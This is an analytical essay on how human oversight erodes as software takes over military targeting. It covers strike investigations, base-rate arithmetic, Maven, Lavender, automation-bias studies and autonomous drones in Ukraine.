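In Uruzgan and at Deir ez-Zor, people who doubted the target typed their doubts into a chat window, and others decided whether to pass them on. In Kabul, the teams supporting the drones could add context only by secure chat. In 2016, Coe recommended better information sharing among analysts to guard against confirmation bias. In 2021, Said recommended much the same, which suggests that the first round of changes had not gone far enough.

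These cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen. Coe said that the people involved "get it right far more often than not", and investigators don't examine every strike this closely. Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and questions the basic methods of the whole drone programme. The Kabul strike's resemblance to those in Uruzgan and Deir ez-Zor supports that view, at least for strikes where identifying the target depends on what crews infer from the air.

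### Why a good test is often wrong

Part of the problem would remain even if every analyst were calm, rested and free of bias. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in a district are fighters, and a crew or a computer correctly flags 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. On average, 9.5 fighters and 49.5 of the 990 others would be flagged, so only about 16 percent of the 59 people flagged would be fighters.

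In general, if p is the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters the test flags, and f the share of others it flags, the chance that a flagged person is a fighter is

P = sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

Checking flagged people a second time can help a lot, but only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The table shows how many people were flagged both times.

| Second look | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share who are fighters |
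|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Fully independent | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Copies the first result half the time | 9.3 | 26.0 | 26% |
| Always copies the first result | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

Extra watching loses most of its benefit when analysts even partly copy an earlier judgment. Analysts who start from the label "ISIS vehicle" are partly copying whoever wrote it, so another hour of their watching is not an independent check. During the Uruzgan operation, the pilot remarked that when he made a radio call, he would find the screeners had typed the same thing. He treated this as agreement between two sources, although both were looking at the same fuzzy picture. A check is much more useful if it comes from someone who hasn't seen the label or from a different kind of evidence.

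A sign is also weaker evidence when it is common among innocent people. Audacy's *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* describes an American surveillance crew that followed an Afghan man for six hours in February 2019 after seeing him with a two-way radio. The Taliban had destroyed the area's mobile phone masts, so local people commonly used such radios. If nine in ten fighters and six in ten other people carried one, seeing a radio would raise the chance that a man was a fighter from 1 percent to only 1.5 percent. White Corollas were similarly common among innocent people in Kabul, so seeing one was also weak evidence.

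The share of fighters in an area matters as much as the quality of the test. If half the people there are enemy soldiers, as might be true close to a front line, 95 percent of those the original test flags are soldiers. Accurate identification in a trench war is therefore weak evidence of how well the same crew or software would do in a city.

The same arithmetic applies to both people and software. Software might have lower error rates than a tired crew, but a program that mistakes a bundle of tools for a rifle in one frame will probably do so in the next, so a thousand similar frames provide much less evidence than a thousand independent looks.

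### The duty to check

The law of war's main rule on verifying targets is in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. If they doubt whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

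Neither the United States nor Turkey has ratified the protocol, but the United States accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also instructed commanders, in its law of war manual, to presume that people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, which include the danger to the attacker's own forces. An honest mistake after reasonable checks is therefore not automatically a violation. This is why Said could find no breach of the law of war in Kabul, even though the assessment of the car was wrong and ten civilians died.

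Better sensors make more checks feasible. A commander with a drone overhead can often wait, look from another angle or ask for a second opinion, while soldiers under fire may have only seconds to decide. Although the law doesn't oblige an army to buy Reaper drones, a committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and have their forces use the technical means available to identify targets.

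Somebody has to check the video for signs that the target is wrong, because collecting it does not by itself fulfil the duty. In Kabul, an extra person watching only for civilians might have noticed the child. But there was little time for such a check, because the team believed the car was carrying a bomb, and at 40 km/h it could have reached the airport in less than five minutes.

The commander in Uruzgan had far more time. The convoy was miles from his soldiers and had turned in another direction, and analysts had reported children more than three hours before the strike. The Predator's pilot could have read the analysts' messages to the commander word for word.

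## How much of target selection do machines already do before a person decides?

The screeners who watched video of the Uruzgan convoy typed out what they saw. Software can now do part of that work. It can pick out and label vehicles and people in drone video, and in some armies it also proposes which ones to attack. The armies that use it generally say that a person still approves each strike, but that person may have chosen the target or merely accepted the software's proposal.

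### From video to a list of targets

Suppose a drone's camera passes over the three trucks under the trees, and software analyses the video before anyone looks at it.

The software first has to detect objects. Engineers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around vehicles. The network then looks for similar shapes in each new frame and draws three boxes at the tree line. It also labels the object in each box and scores the label, perhaps "rocket launcher, 0.81" for the truck with the tubes. A network can give a high score to an object unlike any in its training pictures, such as a farm truck carrying irrigation pipe, so the score is not a reliable probability that the label is correct.

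Next, the software joins the boxes from successive frames into tracks, so that one truck seen in 900 frames counts as one truck. If the launcher drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out the other side, the software may mistakenly attach the launcher's track to the tractor. The software then combines the track with other sources, such as a radio signal from the same field, and ranks it against everything else found that day.

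Somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the software raises an alert. In a hypothetical district with 20 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, a strict setting might flag 12 launchers and 30 other vehicles, while a loose one might flag 18 launchers and 500 other vehicles. The loose setting finds six more launchers, but only about one in 29 of its alerts is right. Whoever picks the setting influences every later decision in the district, possibly weeks before the trucks arrive.

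An officer can reject a wrong nomination but will seldom notice a missing one. With the strict setting, eight launchers never reach anyone's screen.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and that the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

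The name Maven covers both a set of image-recognition programs that label objects in video and satellite pictures and the Maven Smart System, which puts those labels on a map together with other intelligence. By 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command drew on 179 sources of data. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user clicks on an object the software has detected, compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for each weapon that could hit it, and can then order the strike from the same screen. The system can therefore propose both the target and the means of attacking it.

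Impressive figures for how much work this saves appear in the CSIS account, Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Breaking Defense (2025) and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

| Reported result | Where | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell that had over 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war | Army exercises | Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors |
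| One targeting cell went from hours to minutes between detecting a target and engaging it | An exercise | The head of the agency then running Maven's image recognition, quoted by Breaking Defense |
| Targeting is ten times faster with image recognition, and five times faster again with language models | Not specified | An unnamed official of the same agency, quoted in a book that CSIS cites |
| US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days | The 2026 war with Iran | The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by Harper |

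Almost all of these figures come from people who built, ran or used the system, and none measures mistakes. The 2003 comparison is also between an exercise and a war. The direction of change they show is still believable, because Maven's first director said that before such software, his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

Officers could use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. The actual pace over Iran was much slower, averaging about 14 targets struck an hour (13,000 in 38 days). Planners had also probably studied many of the fixed targets before the war, so the pace alone isn't evidence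 that officers were rushing.

Maven is now standard equipment. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Pentagon officials. In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own budget line. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. The US Army has been preparing an eight-hour course for operators (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*).

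Newer versions include large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former Maven technology chief said these can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Image recognition mostly helps with the first of Endsley's levels, perceiving what is there. Language models are supposed to help with the other two, which are much harder to check against a picture. (Anthropic supplied the models until it fell out with the Pentagon in 2026, having refused to drop contract terms that restricted their use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance.)

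### What happened after Maven arrived

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven flagged a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

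The software correctly detected a vehicle. If the survivor's account is true, people misjudged what the vehicle meant. They would not have faced that decision without the software's alert.

Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, the monitoring group that published the investigation with The Intercept, counted 64 alleged American strikes there in the two years before and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes with reports of civilian harm rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes by declaring part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Shabibi accepts that other causes contributed, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used the software. The figures can't show that Maven caused harm, but they are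 evidence against any claim that it brought an obvious improvement.

### Ukraine's video library

Ukraine has had more combat footage to train software on than almost any other country. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on interviews and data up to 2024, describes a defence ministry team called Avengers. In 2022 the team trained software to spot Russian convoys in footage from fixed roadside cameras. After the Russians retreated from the north, vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras, and the software became much less useful. Drone footage showed the same tanks from other angles and at other sizes, so the team had to start labelling again.

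The team built a large set of labelled pictures and a separate test set of difficult cases, with tanks in odd colours, in bushes, or under nets. It also found that several small programs, each trained for a particular drone or camera, were more accurate than one big one.

A system called VEZHA applies this work to live drone video. It ranks the feeds by how much is happening in them, so that analysts watch an assault before an empty field. People still did most of the identifying and logging. The team used automated analysis of recordings only for blurred or high-altitude footage that people find hard to read, because running it on every recording would take too much computing power.

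Ranking feeds this way influences which targets people find, although it doesn't nominate any. Three trucks parked under trees would come low on a list sorted by activity, even though one of them might be about to shell a bridge.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's systems in Gaza come closer to choosing targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) summarises what journalists have reported about them. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, using drone footage, intercepted messages and records of people's movements. Israel has compared Gospel to a glorified spreadsheet and says that a person must approve every attack. Lavender scores individuals on how likely they are to be a threat, using signs such as whom they call, their links on social media and how often they move house.

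Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Six of them told the journalist Yuval Abraham, for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man. The officers also said they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

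The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the report that officers had only seconds was probably wrong. They cite later press coverage to argue that the results reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike. Just Security cites reports that officers often treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision.

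Outsiders can't determine how long the checks took. But if the 20-second account is right even for some of the strikes, the check was inadequate for those strikes. Confirming that a target is male would catch women the system had flagged by mistake, but not civilian men.

A shortage of time would not excuse it either. Twenty officers working eight-hour days could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in about 39 days. An officer may have only moments to decide whether a man is in a particular building, but can investigate who the man is days earlier. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders still made the most important choice when they set the level of certainty, before any officer looked at a name.

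### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under stress.

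The largest experiment on this in a military setting is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, using features such as tail shape. Each person did five practice rounds and ten real ones, with ten or seven seconds per picture. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether it was well tested or still in training, and whether it was right.

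People changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. Those who knew least about AI changed their answers on its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people who knew a little and 16 percent for those who knew most. People seem to become more trusting of AI when they learn a little about it, then careful again as they learn more.

The experiment is limited as evidence about soldiers because its participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible. Switching is also only a rough measure of bias, because some of the advice was correct.

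Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. After advice, the cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time and the civilians 23 percent. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and that their education may be one reason.

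That is encouraging, but the cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, so they needed advice less. They were volunteers in a classroom survey, three years after the civilians had taken theirs, and no one's life depended on the answer. The advice was also often wrong. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen a program be right 200 times in a row has good reason to trust it and little practice at spotting its mistakes. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an American advocacy group, argues that automation bias is strongest under the conditions that make armies want autonomy.

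### The Air Force's trials

In 2025 the US Air Force tested software on a different task, planning how to respond to events in a battle. In the DASH 2 trial in Las Vegas that summer, the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without it, according to Henley (2025). U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* adds that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90.

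Nobody can weigh 300 solutions to one problem, and reading all 6,000 at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours. A commander would therefore see only the few that the software ranked highest and choose among those.

In DASH 3, in September, military planners took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The best program took under a minute and reached 97 percent, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that several tools were tested, in a scenario that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. People might have done better on familiar problems. The software in the trials could also produce plausible but false output, as the title of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show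 Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates.

Planners have to consider fuel, routes and timing, which a computer can calculate from data it already has. The trials did not test whether the target was a launcher or a farm truck. They compared the software's plans with people's, so they don't show whether a person reviewing the software's plans would catch the bad ones. An officer whose own plans are valid half the time is unlikely to improve on a program that is right 97 percent of the time, unless he has information the program lacks.

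### Choosing and approving

The commander who watched the trucks all morning chose the launcher. He had his own reasons for thinking it was a launcher, and he could have picked another target or none. An officer who gets a box on a screen, a score and a button can only approve or refuse, yet he also counts as "in the loop". He can make the strikes more accurate only by refusing some of them, so if he never refuses, the software has in effect selected the targets, regardless of the official procedure.

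When an officer rejects a machine's nominations, commanders notice the good targets he misses. Suppose software makes 100 nominations, of which 90 are right, and an officer checking them independently judges correctly four times in five. He will stop eight of the ten wrong strikes but also turn down 18 good targets. An officer who approves everything will hit all 90 good targets and all ten wrong ones. In a busy headquarters, the 18 missed targets may be obvious the same day, but the eight people or buildings the first officer spared will never appear in a report.

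Time is the easiest condition to measure. Seventy-two seconds may be enough to confirm that an object in a trench is a tank, but it's far too little to find out who lives in a farmhouse. More time doesn't help by itself, as the hours of surveillance before the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes showed.

The officer also needs information the software did not produce. If he sees only the box and the score, he has no basis for disagreeing, however long he looks. The original video would help, and so would a different kind of source, such as a local informant. In July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Requiring this check is better than requiring approval alone. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting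 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

An army could check whether its officers are really choosing targets by adding known false ones to the list and counting how many the officers reject. Airport security services test their X-ray screeners similarly, by adding fake images of weapons to the scans. None of the armies discussed here has published such a count.

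Finally, the officer must have the authority to refuse. The analyst at Deir ez-Zor who doubted that the camp belonged to ISIS had the time and the evidence, but he could only type his doubts into a chat room. Even formal authority may not be enough. If an officer has to justify every refusal to a superior but can approve a strike with one click, he will probably approve most of the doubtful strikes.

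## What happens to information when a weapon selects its own targets?

An officer who approves every target nomination with one click still sees the video, and someone can review it if the strike goes wrong. When a weapon selects its own targets, its video may never reach anyone. The commander has to put what he knows into the weapon before launch, and he may receive no information from it afterwards.

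### The Harpy and the Harop

Before launching a Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition, the crew needs to know that enemy radars are in the search area, or are likely to switch on there during the two hours or so that the weapon is overhead. The crew also needs to know that the weapon's signal library includes the types of radar the enemy uses, and that no friendly or neutral radar of a similar type is transmitting nearby, because nobody can call the weapon off.

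The crew learns little in return. If an enemy radar goes silent, the Harpy may have destroyed it, or its operators may have switched it off to avoid an attack. Either outcome is almost equally good for an air force about to send jets through the area, as long as the radar stays silent. A transmitting radar is also easy to identify, since few civilians own anything that emits a similar signal. The Harpy can therefore do without a report, unlike a weapon that hunts trucks.

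The same manufacturer's Harop has a camera and a two-way data link. Its operator can search an area for hours, pick a target, and break off the dive if someone walks into the picture. Even an abandoned attack leaves the crew with video of the place. In exchange, the Harop needs a link that the enemy can jam. (Some descriptions also give it a radar-seeking mode like the Harpy's.)

In CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre wrote that the Harpy was the only weapon then in use that loitered over a wide area and attacked what it found. He thought it odd that so few countries had copied it, since the technology was decades old and not very sophisticated. Several countries had, by contrast, built automatic systems to protect vehicles from incoming missiles.

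### A missile that needed to know where to look

The US Navy had the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in service from the early 1980s to the early 1990s but never fired one in combat. The missile could fly more than 450 km, follow a search pattern, and attack a ship that its own sensors found.

At roughly 880 km/h, the missile took half an hour to fly that far. A warship moving at 30 knots could travel 28 km in that time, so it might be anywhere within about 2,500 square km of sea. If the sighting was already an hour old at launch, the area grew to about 22,000 square km. Tankers and fishing boats use the same water, so a larger search area made the missile more likely to find one of them first.

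In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts a conversation with a retired naval officer who had trained on the missile. The officer worried mainly about wasting missiles, which were expensive and few, so a captain wanted good reason to think that a valid target was in the area before firing one. A patrol aircraft could provide that evidence, but a captain with an aircraft so close to the enemy could often use it to direct an ordinary attack instead. The missile was most useful in the narrow case where someone had found the enemy recently but could not keep watching.

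### Choosing the search area

The same problem arises on land. *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* quotes Justin Bronk of RUSI on the first version of Brimstone, a missile that experts think Britain has supplied to Ukraine. Users assign the missile a "target grid", where it can find and destroy tanks or other vehicles, so they have to know beforehand whose vehicles are there.

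Suppose a weapon searches a district that contains one rocket launcher and 50 other trucks. Its software recognises the launcher 90 percent of the time and mistakes any other truck for a launcher 2 percent of the time. The weapon comes across the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it labels a launcher. It will hit the launcher about 57 percent of the time and one of the other trucks about 40 percent of the time. Otherwise it will attack nothing.

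If surveillance has already shown which quarter of the district the launcher is in, the weapon might meet only 12 other trucks. With the same software, the chance of hitting the launcher then rises to 80 percent and the chance of hitting the wrong truck falls to 12 percent. An army that lets weapons select targets therefore needs more surveillance before launch if it wants to avoid hitting the wrong truck.

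A commander can program some of that knowledge into the weapon. He can rule out strikes within a circle around the farmhouse, or during the half hour when the children leave for school. He cannot easily program in the fact that the white van comes on Mondays and that a different van would be suspicious. The information also starts to go out of date at launch. If the family's cousins arrive while the weapon is in the air, a person watching live video might notice them, but the weapon will still be using the instructions it was launched with.

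### Three jobs for software in Ukraine

News reports use "AI drone" and "autonomous drone" for software that does quite different jobs. The table lists these jobs separately and gives the rough status of each in late 2026.

| Job | What the person does | What the software does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Marks one target | Steers the drone to it | In wide use on both sides |
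| Recognition | Accepts or rejects a proposed target | Finds and labels possible targets | In use on some drones |
| Autonomous selection | Sets a place and a type of target | Picks the object and attacks it | Russian attacks on a small scale; Ukrainian tests |

Terminal guidance loses little information, because the operator watches video until he marks the target. Many newer systems keep tracking the target when jamming starts, according to NDTV's *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*. A drone flying at 90 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds and the last 2 km in 80. If the link fails during that time, the operator cannot call off the attack or see the result, but he knows which vehicle he marked and where it was.

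Recognition software also keeps the operator informed, provided the link lasts until he decides. Radio Svoboda (2026), the Ukrainian service of RFE/RL, quotes an enthusiastic description of a program that can detect a target a kilometre away and draw a square around it before a person notices anything. The headline refers to strikes "without an operator", but the square only proposes a target, and a person or a system must still act on it.

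A drone's hardware reveals little about whether its software is choosing targets or only steering toward one that a person has marked. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian long-range weapons by the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute, finds that steering to a marked target takes only a computer the size of a credit card. A somewhat more expensive commercial module, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, can also detect and classify targets. Molfar argues that removing the operator's confirmation then requires no new hardware or software. Investigators who find a Jetson in a wreck therefore know that the drone could have chosen its own target, but they can't tell from the module whether it did.

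### How much does guidance improve accuracy?

| Source | Without guidance software | With it |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, from interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| David Kirichenko, for the US Army War College | 30–50% | About 80% |

The figures from the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy cover drones that can navigate by themselves, including on the final approach. According to the study, crews often needed only one or two of these drones per target instead of eight or nine. That fits the percentages, since a drone that hits 15 percent of the time needs between six and seven attempts on average. But some of the people interviewed sell the equipment, and a hit could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. Kirichenko (2025) gives a much higher hit rate for ordinary drones, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, even though both sources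 put the rate for self-navigating drones near 80 percent.

Other manufacturers have been less impressed. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), one Ukrainian drone maker who had tested such systems for almost two years called them still "raw". They worked on fixed-wing drones but had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS reported recognition at an average of 1 km in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions. The two sources were probably describing different drones, and the software has also had another 18 months to improve.

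Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use, gives the largest figure. He told NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". Better aim alone cannot explain that figure, because raising a 15 percent hit rate to 100 percent is only about a sevenfold improvement. He may have been thinking of how many drones one person could control.

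None of these rates measures whether the drone hit the right target. Stepanenko describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet, a loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. An observer could see that mistake because a camera recorded it, but a drone that flew accurately into a farm truck would probably count as a hit.

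### Has a drone already chosen its own target?

The published answers differ partly because they date from different times. CSIS, using data up to 2024, found that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. But CSIS defined autonomy as the ability to pursue goals with little supervision in complex surroundings, a much higher bar than selecting and attacking a target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which is undated, used more than a dozen interviews to reach a similar conclusion about weapons that navigate, detect, select and strike in one package.

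By June 2025, Stepanenko was reporting a possible exception. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert had described a Russian drone that reportedly found and selected targets without asking an operator to authorise the strike. The expert said the drones flew in groups of up to six and had coloured wings so they could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day as a test. Stepanenko still wrote that neither side had used such drones at scale, which was reasonable given that Ukraine used about 11,000 drones a day that year.

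The strongest evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, where a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station on 6 July 2026 and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Russian operators had sent the drone to that gas station, where it was to choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building on the way.

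Ukrainian investigators reached this conclusion partly because the drones they recovered had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was also flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article. The Jetson module was not encrypted, so experts could examine its stored pictures of the terrain and the code that showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise.

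The strike is nevertheless a borderline case under the two official definitions. If the gas station was the target, people selected it and the software only chose where to hit it. If the drone was free to attack any propane tank it recognised in the area, the software selected the target. The missing antennas show that nobody could approve or stop the attack, but they don't show how much freedom the drone had to choose a target.

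Ukraine says its principle is to keep a human in the loop for combat decisions. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, said in June that people might eventually slow those decisions down, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said in late July that Ukraine had tested drones that selected their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that no deaths from those tests had been reported.

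That month, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous drones striking Russian supply lines, but the word "autonomous" alone leaves open whether a pilot picked each target. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield but plausibly could within a few years. So it is no longer accurate to say that such weapons have never been used in this war, although the great majority of attack drones still seem to depend on a person to choose the target.

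In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data connection, but nobody has publicly established whether they chose their own targets or killed anyone. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software to stop Russia from copying it. If Russia does the same, investigators may be unable to read the computers in the drones they recover, which could make future cases harder to settle.

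### What the commander no longer hears

The ability to attack without an operator is most useful where jamming has cut the data link. The weapon can still attack there, but it cannot send back video, so the commander may lose the damage assessment, any warning of a software fault, and whatever else the camera recorded on the way.

Suppose an army wants to destroy ten launchers, and each self-guided drone succeeds three times in four. If the commander can see the results, he sends ten drones, then one more at each launcher that survived. On average, this takes 12.5 drones and destroys 94 percent of the launchers. If he can't see the results, he has to send two drones at every launcher, 20 in all, to destroy the same share.

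That is a real disadvantage, but jamming puts piloted drones at a greater one. At a 15 percent success rate, it would take about 62 piloted drones to reach the same 94 percent, even if the commander saw every result. An army that needs to hit ten known launchers is better off with the self-guided drones, provided their failures are independent of one another, which they may not be. If the first drone missed because its software could not recognise a launcher under a net, the second will probably miss too, and the commander won't know that the net was the reason.

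If a drone searches 40 square km for a target and sends nothing back, the commander may not know where it exploded or what was there. A surveillance drone that covers 200 square km an hour would need 12 minutes just to search that area for the wreck, or five hours if the weapon had searched 1,000 square km. An artillery shell sends no video either, but the gun crew knows where it aimed. Kramer notes that some experts nonetheless consider AI-guided weapons safer than shells, which cannot detect what they are about to hit.

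Mistakes also continue for longer. If an army launches r weapons a day, a share q of them attack the wrong thing because of the same fault, and it takes d days for someone to notice, the expected number of wrong attacks is

N = r × q × d

If an army launches 20 weapons a day and a fault affects one in ten, it will have made 20 wrong attacks if it takes ten days to notice the fault. If pilots are watching and report the fault within two hours, the expected number is well under one. A pilot who sees pipes on the back of a truck can also steer away before the fault harms anyone.

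Molfar suggests that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter to Russia, because such weapons are cheap enough to send in large numbers. This holds only if every error is a harmless miss, such as a strike on an empty field, because sending more drones also increases the number that hit something like a bus by mistake.

The lost video would have had other uses too. By the earlier estimate, an FPV drone can show its pilot about 2 square km in ten minutes of searching, and its crew may notice a new trench or a second launcher on the way. CSIS adds that recognition software needs a constant supply of new footage to stay accurate, because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. A drone that explodes without sending back video provides no footage for improving the next version of the software. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the Russian drones failed to explode, and the Ukrainians who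 took them apart may have learned more about how they performed than the unit that launched them.

### Ways to get some of it back

The most obvious remedy is a second drone that watches from a distance and can show the strike and its aftermath. This drone needs a working link of its own, which jamming makes difficult but not always impossible. A jammer works by drowning out the signal at a receiver. The receiver for commands is on the drone, which may be flying straight at the jammer, while the receiver for video is with the crew, several kilometres away. A drone that can no longer receive commands can therefore sometimes still send video.

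Stepanenko cites the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who said in summer 2024 that Russia placed jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact with a drone after launch. A surveillance drone launched from the Ukrainian side would have the same problem unless it could fly higher or take another route.

A drone that transmits what it sees is also easier to detect, because both armies listen for drones' radio signals. The group of six over Zaporizhzhia could not report anything, but its radio silence gave it some surprise. Signals from an observation drone nearby could have alerted the defenders.

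One compromise is to send less data. The 12-kilobyte still pictures that Scharre proposed take about two seconds to transmit over a very slow link, and a drone flying at 90 km/h covers 50 metres in that time. A weapon could send one picture just before it hits, which would show what it had chosen but not whether the warhead went off. The picture would also arrive too late for the commander to stop the attack.

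A drone that returns from its mission can bring back its recordings. In May 2025 a Ukrainian startup announced trials of GOGOL-M, a "mothership" drone that carries two FPV attack drones. Stepanenko reports official claims that such a craft can strike up to 300 km away, but can return for another flight only if it stays within 100 km. On a 300 km mission, the recordings would be lost with the aircraft. On a mission within 100 km, if it circled long enough to film the attacks, it could deliver a damage assessment perhaps an hour or two later. That would be soon enough if the target were a bridge, but a missile launcher could have driven away by then.

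Fibre-optic cable solves the problem more completely. It carries video until impact, and the enemy cannot jam it. Stepanenko found that both armies turned to making more fibre-controlled drones after having trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025. Sass, in *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, gives their reach as up to 30 km from the front. Within that distance, jamming alone is a weak reason to let a drone choose its own target, although cables snag and their weight reduces the amount of explosive a drone can carry.

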